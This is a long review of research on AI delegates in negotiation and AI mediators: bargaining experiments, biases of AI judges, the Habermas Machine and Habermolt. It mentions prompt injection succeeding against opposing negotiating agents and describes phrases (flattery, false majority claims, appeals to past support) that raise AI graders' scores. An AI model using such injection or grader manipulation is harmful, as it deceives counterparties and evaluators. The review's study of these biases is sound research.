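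The buyers' result is weak evidence that tough instructions are useless. Its p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of nearly plus or minus $4, so an aggressive instruction could have saved a buyer as much as having Opus did, and the experiment would probably not have detected it. The higher asking prices may also have helped sellers, unless those sellers owned more valuable items.

Instructions mattered much more in *Agentic Interactions*, a study by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra. Each participant wrote instructions for AI agents negotiating the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry, one set for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions in as many simulated negotiations as they liked, and they earned a bonus based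 on how much of the surplus their agents won. Since everyone had the same goal and the same alternatives, differences in taste or need should not have affected the results.

Personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in outcomes, even though the agents did not know who had written their instructions. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63 per cent. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* reports that gender and personality sometimes predicted the opposite results from those in face-to-face bargaining. Someone who does badly in person may therefore do well through an agent, and vice versa.

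According to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference", which is almost the opposite of what Anthropic found. The two experiments gave people different control over their agents. In the car sale, people wrote a whole playbook, which may have left the model fewer decisions to make. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed people and turned their answers into instructions, so someone who was bad at writing prompts could still have a well-instructed agent. An interview might reduce the advantage of people who are good at writing prompts, but neither experiment tested this by comparing people who were interviewed with people who wrote their own instructions.

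An agent's tone may also matter. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, warm and sociable agents did consistently better than cold ones in the large international competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Anthropic likewise found no benefit from aggression. The competition also showed that prompt injection, or slipping text into the conversation that makes the other side's AI act against its instructions, could work well. A party with technical expertise could use such attacks and defend against them, but most communities don't have that expertise.

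### The cost of being labelled an AI

A party may also get a worse deal simply because an AI represents it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. People made every decision, but players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI and did not see their own label.

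In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.73 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.88 earned by those labelled as human. The gap started with the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI, who did not know they had that label, made a similar distinction.

Exclusion accounted for only 29 per cent of the gap. "AI" players joined 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for "human" players, so most of the gap came from the worse terms "AI" players got in the agreements they did join. They earned less even when all three players agreed to the split. A unanimous compromise can therefore still disadvantage some parties, and a rule requiring every community to be included would not prevent this.

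Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others read that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.16 a round in the first case and £0.15 in the second. People showed little sign of treating an AI better because someone depended on it, although the experiment could not quite rule out a modest difference.

The gap was nearly twice as large when most players in the group were labelled as human. If real delegates get the same treatment, the penalty will be largest for people who use one while others still negotiate in person. A company that can afford a human negotiator could avoid the penalty, while a tenant with a free AI delegate could not. Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote *The Automated but Risky Game*, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, but a weak party that discloses its delegate may receive lower offers. If AI agents handled both sides, the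 penalty might disappear, since the experiment measured only how people reacted to the label.

### Equalisers or amplifiers

These findings bear on a dispute about whether AI delegates will reduce or increase inequality in bargaining. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes the hopeful case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because the people affected have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Governments then impose one rule on everyone.

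Krier thinks AI delegates could remove most of these costs. If a factory owner wants to pollute more, the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost at once and name a single price for accepting it. Today each resident has too little at stake to organise the others, which is why a polluter can more easily build in a poor neighbourhood than a rich one. So that poor people aren't left out, Krier proposes that governments or charities pay for a baseline delegate, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he expects the cost of a delegate to fall towards zero.

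Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, are more worried. They describe three kinds of unequal access to AI agents: some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some can afford only one while others run thousands. These disadvantages can add up, and people who are better at using agents will get more out of the same one. Companies also have a commercial reason to offer a basic agent cheaply and charge more for a better one. Sharp and colleagues think agents could reduce inequality under the right conditions, and they discuss a "universal basic agency" that would entitle every citizen to a minimum of AI help.

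The best evidence for Krier's view is that a good delegate can do well for someone who can't negotiate. Most people couldn't afford a human negotiator as good as GPT-5, which matched or beat the trained business students in the study by Zhu, Cui and colleagues. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues, people who only received the AI's advice often changed or ignored it and went back to less valuable trades, while a delegate made the more valuable trades for its user. However, the evidence that individuals gained by delegating was only suggestive.

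*Project Deal* also offers Krier some support. Its agents sold things that might otherwise have gone unsold, and 46 per cent of participants who answered said they would pay for such a service. But Anthropic did not run a market in which people traded for themselves, so nobody knows whether participants with Haiku did better or worse than they would have without an agent.

In the same experiment, people with Haiku made fewer deals and got worse prices, which supports Sharp and colleagues on the quality of agents. *Agentic Interactions* supports them on skill, and Zhang and colleagues found that stronger agents take more from weaker ones. Sharp and colleagues cite *The Automated but Risky Game* as evidence that a company's agent can consistently exploit a consumer's. But shoppers with a weak agent in that study lost only 1 to 2 per cent on average. Sellers suffered the large losses, so a small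 supplier dealing with a big retailer is at greater risk. None of these experiments tested what a party gains from running many agents at once.

Both sides could be right, because they compare a weak delegate with different things. Suppose community B has no time to join the talks about the shared assistant and would get 20 of the 100 points without a delegate. A free delegate gets it 40, and one as good as A's would get it 50. Krier would emphasise the 20 points B gained, and Sharp and colleagues the 10 it still lacks. But if A would otherwise have bargained in person and now sends a much stronger delegate than B's, B could end up below 20. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, reach a similar conclusion for whole markets. Agents make it easier to search and write contracts, but they can also flood markets with messages and make prices harder to compare, and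 only evidence can show which effect is larger.

Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal and capable, since he expects users to identify bad ones quickly and leave. The survey in *Project Deal* gives reason to doubt this, because people rated weak and strong agents' deals as equally fair, and customers who see no problem have no reason to switch. A public baseline could not rely on complaints to reveal poor quality either, so someone would have to test the free delegate regularly against the best agents companies use. A delegate that was good enough last year may be easy to exploit now. The service would also need something like Anthropic's interview, so that people who write poor instructions don't lose the delegate's benefits.

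Krier acknowledges that equally capable delegates would still leave the parties unequal in wealth and rights. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, not because he minds pollution less. Krier also accepts that someone must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, the question that the piano player and the trumpeter could not settle. He leaves that decision to existing law and democratic politics.

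In conflicts over values, much depends on whether people bargain with money. Krier wants prices to settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes to settle community values such as a neighbourhood's character. But he later has a developer's delegate find the price at which every homeowner would accept an ugly building that would change the neighbourhood's character. An equal vote would give a resident with no savings as much say as the richest homeowner, but when residents are offered payment, their need for money affects how strongly they can object, however good their delegates are.

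## AI judges that favour longer and more persuasive arguments

Residents with no savings can still make an argument to an AI mediator that reads written submissions instead of collecting bids, but better writers may gain the advantage that richer parties would have in a market. Suppose communities A and B care equally about the rules of their shared assistant and have equally good alternatives. A sends ten well-organised pages and B sends two clumsy paragraphs. A mediator that mistakes length or fluency for strength of conviction would give A more than half the points, which Nash's formula would not justify. The same could happen in groups that use the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts a common statement from what each participant writes.

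Most of the evidence comes from AI judges, which are language models that read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Developers use them to compare chatbots because human raters are slow and expensive. AI judges tend to prefer longer text whatever its quality, which is called verbosity bias.

### The same list twice

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether AI judges favour longer answers. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information. They then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that a list of five points became a list of ten that made each point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. All three rated identical answers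 as a tie, so they were not choosing at random.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also found a bias towards length in how arguments are judged. Models told to write 100, 200 or 300 words debated each other before a GPT-4 Turbo judge. Debaters' ratings rose with the word count, and the judge sometimes preferred a longer argument to a shorter, more truthful one.

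### Taking length out of the score

The bias also distorted AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares chatbots with a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. A chatbot's win rate is the average probability that an AI judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily change this score by prompting a model to give more or less detail. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50 per cent against itself by definition. It scored 22.9 per cent when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible.

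Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(*M* + φ × tanh(Δ/*s*) + *I*)

*M* is the chatbot's quality relative to the baseline, and *I* adjusts for how hard each instruction is. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word adds less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The logistic function turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero becomes 50 per cent.

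After estimating these quantities, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and recalculate the win rate. This predicts what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. For example, suppose two chatbots are equally good, φ is 1 and one chatbot's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The judge would prefer the longer answers 68 per cent of the time, and the correction lowers this to 50 per cent.

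With length control, the baseline's score varied only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The leaderboard's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests the correction removed more bias than real quality. Developers could still game the score to some extent. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent depending on how long its answers were supposed to be.

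A mediator would have trouble using this method. The regression estimates each chatbot's length effect from hundreds of comparisons, but a community submits one statement. The method also assumes that length should not affect the verdict. A community may write more because a rule affects it in more ways, and the correction would remove that information along with the padding.

### Newer judges

Whether verbosity bias has shrunk, vanished or reversed depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, practically zero. However, they used only one prompt template and do not consider the problem solved.

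*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models more directly. In 50 pairs of answers, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Other pairs had the same content with and without markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. In the table, +1 means that the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, and −1 means that it always chose the shorter or unformatted one.

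| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama 3.3-70B had one of the lowest correlations in the tests by Norman and colleagues (0.0011) but the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test. In ordinary answers, length varies with accuracy, clarity and much else, which can hide a bias towards padding. Soumik's pairs come much closer to varying length alone, so they are better evidence about this bias.

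Formatting influenced most of these judges more than length did, and more than it influenced people. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. An AI mediator might therefore favour a community that presents its points under headings over one that makes the same points in a plain letter.

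AI judges from late 2026 show a clear bias against padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five current models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The judges read pairs of correct answers to 500 maths and science questions, in which one answer was clearer than the other. When padding was added to the clearer answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 9 percentage points more often. All five current judges chose it 10 to 19 points less often, even though the prompt told them to ignore length.

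An emotional tone lowered an answer's chances of being chosen far more. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the current judges chose it 55 to 77 points less often, compared with 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of this drop may be sound judgement, because the judges were told to consider helpfulness and an emotional tone can make a solution harder to follow. In one rewrite, for example, an angry voice scolds the reader before adding up the prices of two cars.

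Emotion is rarely relevant to arithmetic, but people in a conflict over values are often angry or afraid for good reason. If current models also penalise an emotional tone in a community's statement, the advantage moves from whoever writes most to whoever writes calmly and briefly, which is easier for a company's lawyers than for a family that fears for its school.

An operator can also make the mediator easier to sway by choosing a cheaper model. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the current judges. In one test, they added a sentence claiming that 60 to 90 per cent of people preferred the worse answer. Beyond the changes expected by chance, this changed 6 of every 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26 and 27 of every 100 by two decision models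 based on it. Parties to a value compromise often claim that most people agree with them.

### Flattery, labels and confident falsehoods

Some persuasive phrases raise an AI judge's score even when they add nothing to the argument. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade wrong solutions to maths problems on a scale of 0 to 5, then added a sentence using one of seven techniques, such as flattering the grader, citing an expert's approval or asking for pity.

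The most effective technique was a sentence claiming that the solution followed reasoning the grader had supported before. Where it raised scores, the average increase was 3.55 per cent. The largest was 8 per cent, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average grade on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2 per cent. Appeals to reciprocity, which mentioned the effort behind the solution, worked in 23 of the 24 combinations of four main judges and six problem sets. Appeals to pity worked in only seven and sometimes lowered the grade.

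These effects are small, and a third of a point would rarely turn a bad solution into a good one, but it might decide the outcome when a mediator compares two nearly equal claims. Hwang and colleagues found that combining techniques increased the effect, that larger models were not much more resistant, and that warning prompts helped only partly. They tested judges from 2025 or earlier, and the later results on padding and emotion show that a cue that raises scores can come to lower them within a few model generations.

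Labels can also sway AI judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and a Gemini model favoured answers labelled "expert" over those labelled "human", and both over answers labelled as AI-written. If this carries over to mediation, a community that can afford to have an expert sign its submission could gain an advantage even if the expert adds no new argument.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tests whether a confident tone sways an AI judge. One model gives the correct answer to a question in neutral language, and another defends a false answer in forceful, emotional language under the same word limit. The judge picks the answer it considers correct and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. When it picks the false answer, the rhetoric may be the cause, but the judge may also have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. Separating these explanations would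 require also testing the same false answer in neutral language.

### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

The parties to a value compromise disagree about what the right answer is, so nobody can show that the mediator chose the wrong one. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured persuasion without relying on a right answer. They used 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, each party had one advocate, and an AI judge decided the case.

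Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so the merits of the cases cancelled out. If the quality of the advocacy had no influence, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability by a pair of advocates as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other, and *n* is the number of cases. An advocate that wins 75 per cent of the time gives a persuadability of 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5.

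All 20 judge set-ups were persuadable. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of cases on average across the pairs of advocates, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent. With the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as judges, the range was 66 to 79 per cent.

Suppose an AI mediator as persuadable as those large models had to settle 20 disputed clauses in the rules for the shared assistant. Two equally good advocates would each win about 10. If GPT-5.1 argued for A and GPT-4o argued for B, A would win 13 to 16 of the clauses. A mediator that can write a middle version of each clause might produce a smaller gap, but it might also lean slightly towards A in all 20.

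A judge can have a low score without deciding cases on their merits. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the hardest judge to sway on average, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties, 58 per cent of its verdicts reversed, close to the rate expected from random choice. The order also changed 11 to 18 per cent of verdicts by the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Soumik found almost no preference for either position, but Soumik's judges compared identical answers and could call a tie, while Suttle and Lillis's judges had to choose a winner in a hard case.

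Suttle and Lillis also asked whether the stronger advocates won because they found better legal points or because they presented them better. In half of the experiment, the advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weak advocates had lost mainly because they missed good points, the summary should have closed most of the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a separate test, two advocates each argued against a copy of itself that lacked the summary. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Having better arguments therefore helped, but much of the stronger advocates' advantage seems to have come from how they selected, organised and expressed their points. Giving B's delegate a list of good arguments may not make it equal to A's.

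Suttle and Lillis stress that being open to argument is also part of a judge's job, and the same is true of a mediator. A community that explains its reasons well may reveal a solution that suits everyone, and a mediator that ignored explanations would miss it. The effect is unfair to the extent that a better statement sways the mediator without telling it anything new about what the community wants.

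### Persuading the people who must agree

Even when a mediator is neutral, the communities must decide whether to accept the compromise it proposes, and AI systems can influence that decision. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with people, in experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting it well made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual.

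The models persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. Padding that repeats a point, by contrast, adds no new claims. A community could therefore do well with both audiences by sending the mediator a short, dense statement and giving voters a chatbot that answers every objection with a factual claim.

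*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled people in written conversations. If A can afford a persuasive model and B has only volunteers, A might persuade B's members to accept a draft that serves them badly. Their approval would be weak evidence that the compromise is fair. But people may be harder to persuade about rules they will have to live under than about a political issue in an experiment.

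### A test with fixed preferences

Researchers could test whether eloquence affects a value compromise by holding a party's preferences fixed and changing only how it expresses them. They would begin with a table of how much each community values every possible clause, as in the negotiation experiments on cars and jobs. From B's table they would write several statements with the same content, varying the length, the formatting, and whether the tone is calm or angry. The mediator would read one of these statements and A's unchanged statement, then draft an agreement. The researchers would then use the hidden tables to calculate what that agreement is worth to each side.

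If B's result changes with the wording, the wording has given one party power that preferences and outside options can't explain. Researchers can detect this without knowing which agreement is right. They should also give A the polished statement in some runs and swap the order of the submissions. As Lukassen and colleagues point out, a judge that penalises padding looks unbiased when only the weaker answer is padded, because it would have rejected that answer anyway.

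Language models also vary in their answers to identical prompts. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), models chose an option for a group whose members had different preferences. Repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8.0 per cent of cases for a GPT model, 20.4 per cent for Claude and 10.0 per cent for Qwen. A test of wording has to subtract this variation, which Lukassen and colleagues measure by repeating every original prompt. If a new wording changes 26 of 100 verdicts and repetition changes 10, they attribute 16 to the wording. This estimate is cautious because chance will sometimes reverse a change that the wording caused.

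Keeping the content fixed is the hardest part, especially if an AI does the polishing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people more often argued from personal experience, while essays written with heavy AI help relied more on statistics, logic and expert opinion. AI help also increased emotional language. Polishing could therefore replace a family's account of how a rule affected it with a statistic the family never mentioned. Before the mediator sees the statements, independent readers should try to reconstruct B's table from each version. If their tables differ, the versions differ in content as well as style.

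This also limits the remedy of having the mediator rewrite all submissions in the same plain style. Rewriting would remove differences in length and formatting, but it could also remove reasons, so each community would need to check and correct its rewritten statement before the mediator weighs it.

Researchers studying real communities have no hidden table of values, but they could measure how well the draft reflects each person's opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does this for AI summaries of public consultations, using a small language model trained on human ratings. The model's scores would also need to be tested for bias from length and style, or the same bias could affect both the draft and its evaluation.

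No published study appears to have run the full test on a value compromise. Suttle and Lillis come closest, because each party in their cases wants the same verdict whichever advocate represents it. But their judges declare winners, while a mediator has to find terms both sides can accept. The full test would also show whether better writing helps a party as much as a higher first offer or a better outside option.

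## The Habermas Machine: whose opinion shapes the common statement?

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, to find common ground in small groups. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of the mediator with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The groups discussed political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

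### Sixteen drafts and a simulated election

Each person gives the machine their opinion in private, and group members never talk to each other. A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question.

1. Each person writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
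4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winning draft.
5. The machine repeats this several times and shows the group the winners. The people rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's choice.
6. Each person writes a critique of the chosen statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

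People therefore vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, with extra training on the statements and rankings of earlier groups.

The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins, but sometimes there is no such draft. Suppose nine people rank drafts X, Y and Z:

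| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |

Seven people prefer X to Y, six prefer Y to Z, and five prefer Z to X, so every draft loses to another one. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, each as strong as its weakest step. X beats Y with seven votes and Y beats Z with six, so X has an indirect win over Z with a strength of six, which is more than the five votes for Z's direct win over X. X also ranks ahead of Y, because its direct win has a strength of seven and Y's indirect win over X has a strength of only five. X therefore wins the election.

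The method also prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting its vote. This is useful when a language model writes the drafts, because several may say almost the same thing.

Rankings leave out how well each person would do without an agreement and how strongly each person feels, both of which count in Nash's formula. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, see an advantage in this omission. If a system adds up strengths of preference, people may gain by overstating how much they like or dislike a draft.

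But being in the majority becomes a source of power instead. If three people in a group of five rank the same draft first, it wins, however much the other two dislike it. If the two communities with a shared assistant used such a mediator, the one with more people in the group would have the advantage, so they would first have to agree on how many people each could send.

### How much weight minorities had

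To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statements in 56 per cent of cases and the mediators' in 44 per cent. This comparison left out the critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. But people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after an adjustment for length.

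Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also measured whose opinions shaped the statements. They converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning and placed it on a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question. They estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the statement's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share. This rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. With the majority at 1 on the line and the minority at 0, the first statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64.

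The critiques probably helped because the first statement leaned towards the majority, which gave minorities more to object to. People also preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time, so the change did not reduce the group's support. However, the weight measures only where a statement falls between yes and no, so a statement could fall at a fair point and still leave out the minority's reasons.

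People's own views moved towards the majority. After the discussions, the majority had grown in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority had grown in 20 to 26 per cent. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, agreement did not increase.

The minority may have been persuaded or may have given in to pressure. Pressure is the less likely explanation, because participants almost never said they felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further in that direction.

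These groups did not have to live under the statements they chose, and nobody could get something better by refusing to agree. The experiments therefore don't show how the machine would work when a party can walk away. Tessler, Evans and colleagues see its statements as proposals that people can critique, approve or reject, and expect a vote or a negotiation to follow in some cases. A good outside option could still give a party more power at that stage.

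### A misread ballot and a missing draft

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also tested the machine with some of its parts removed. The simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The machine's success therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts people's votes, and it may predict some people's votes better than others'.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare a poor prediction of someone's preferences to a confusing ballot. If the model misreads people who struggle to put their views into words, the statement may reflect the preferences of more articulate people. People who don't write standard English face a similar risk, because language models may predict their preferences less accurately. They present this as a danger but do not report how large the effect is in the Habermas Machine.

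One wrongly predicted ranking can change a close result. In the example with nine people, X wins. Suppose the model predicts the ranking of one of X's four supporters exactly backwards, as Z, Y, X. Six people now appear to prefer Z to X, so the strength of Z's direct win over X rises to six. Only five appear to prefer Y to Z, so the strength of X's indirect win over Z falls to five, and Z wins.

The group's real vote can't correct this if X is not among the drafts people see. The misread person can object in a critique, but that means writing another paragraph, and writing may be what this person finds hard.

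Equal votes also don't help a view that is missing from all 16 drafts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues kept the language model from repeating a draft word for word, but took no special steps to make the drafts represent the whole group. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, warn that this gives the model control over the agenda. Its drafts have the same influence as a party's first draft in a negotiation, even though the model is not a party.

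Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss several remedies, most of which are still only proposals:

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence with this kind of mediator |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads some people | Train it on more varied people and ways of writing | Proposal; training on people's rankings did help in general |
| The model misreads some people | Show people their predicted rankings and let them make corrections | Proposal |
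| The model misreads some people | Ask a clarifying question when the prediction is uncertain | Proposal |
| The model misreads some people | Count a range of likely rankings instead of one best guess | Proposal |
| The drafts leave out a view | Check that the drafts together match the spread of opinions | Proposal |
| The result neglects a minority | Let people critique the first statement | Tested: minority weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36 |
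| The result neglects a minority | Use a rule that gives dissenters more weight | A 2022 predecessor explored several rules |

The evidence that training helps is that the small Chinchilla-based system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that was only given a prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so a current model might predict people's rankings better without special training.

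Blair and Larson tried to build fairness into how the statement is written. In their system, a language model that has read a person's opinion stands in for that person by assigning a probability to each possible next word. The system searches for the statement whose worst fit with any stand-in is as good as possible. In simulations, its statements had a better worst fit than the Habermas Machine's did. But each stand-in depends on the model's reading of what a person wrote, so this doesn't help someone whose writing the model misunderstands.

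Blair and Larson also describe a lottery over statements that maximises the Nash product. Suppose three people value only statement X and two value only statement Y. The Schulze method picks X. If *p* is X's chance in the lottery, the product is *p*³(1 − *p*)², which is largest at *p* = 0.6, so Y wins 40 per cent of the time. In general, no subgroup could make all its members better off by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its choice. The product contains no disagreement payoffs, so outside options don't count here either. The lottery protects minorities well in theory, but two communities may not want to choose a school's rules at random.

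Another approach is to help people write. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) argues that institutions develop their own ways of writing and may ignore contributions that don't follow them. Sharoff describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses language models to simplify official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92 to 96 per cent of the sentences it examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Sharoff thinks language models could also turn personal stories into structured arguments. Such rewriting might help a mediator predict a person's vote, but it can also change what the person meant.

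### Unusual opinions in long summaries

In a group of five, everyone can read the statement and object to it. For 1,000 residents, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these in clusters of ten, and then combine the results into one statement. The method, which still needs testing, would let people inspect each step, but it could also drop a minority's view early. For example, 100 residents who share a view could each be seated at a different table. If every table's statement left out its one dissenter, their view would disappear before the machine combined any statements.

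*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, represent individual opinions when they read and summarise them all at once. The questions were what President Trump's tariffs would do to the United States and how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The study's own judge model then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

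Every model represented people less well if they thought they were in a minority. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by less than 0.1.

People can be wrong about how common their opinion is, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content. One person, for example, welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Most models also represented these opinions less well on the two questions. Across ten topics with 300 opinions each, all 18 models represented them less well, by an average of 0.031 to 0.040. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was about 0.001.

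The two minorities had little overlap, and the models seem to have missed them for different reasons. People who felt they were in a minority tended to write less confidently or clearly, often using phrases such as "I'm not sure". The opinions with unusual content were often clear, but the models concentrated on common themes.

Some gap is reasonable, since a short summary can't give one person's view as much space as a view that half the public shares. The judge model may also have trouble recognising unusual opinions, since its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.5. But a hesitant tone is a poor reason to give an opinion less weight, and this finding supports the warning about people who struggle to express themselves. The 18 models wrote their summaries without simulated votes or critiques, so the Habermas Machine might do better.

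### Habermolt: AI representatives replace the people

On the public website Habermolt, AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of people who may not be there. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then checks regularly for new discussions and joins those it judges its notes to cover. In each discussion, it writes an opinion, ranks the proposed statements and can add a statement of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement. The agents represent their users, but they don't trade concessions as negotiators do.

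Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion. They used cosine similarity, which compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent two texts' meanings and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes alone | 0.745 | 766 |
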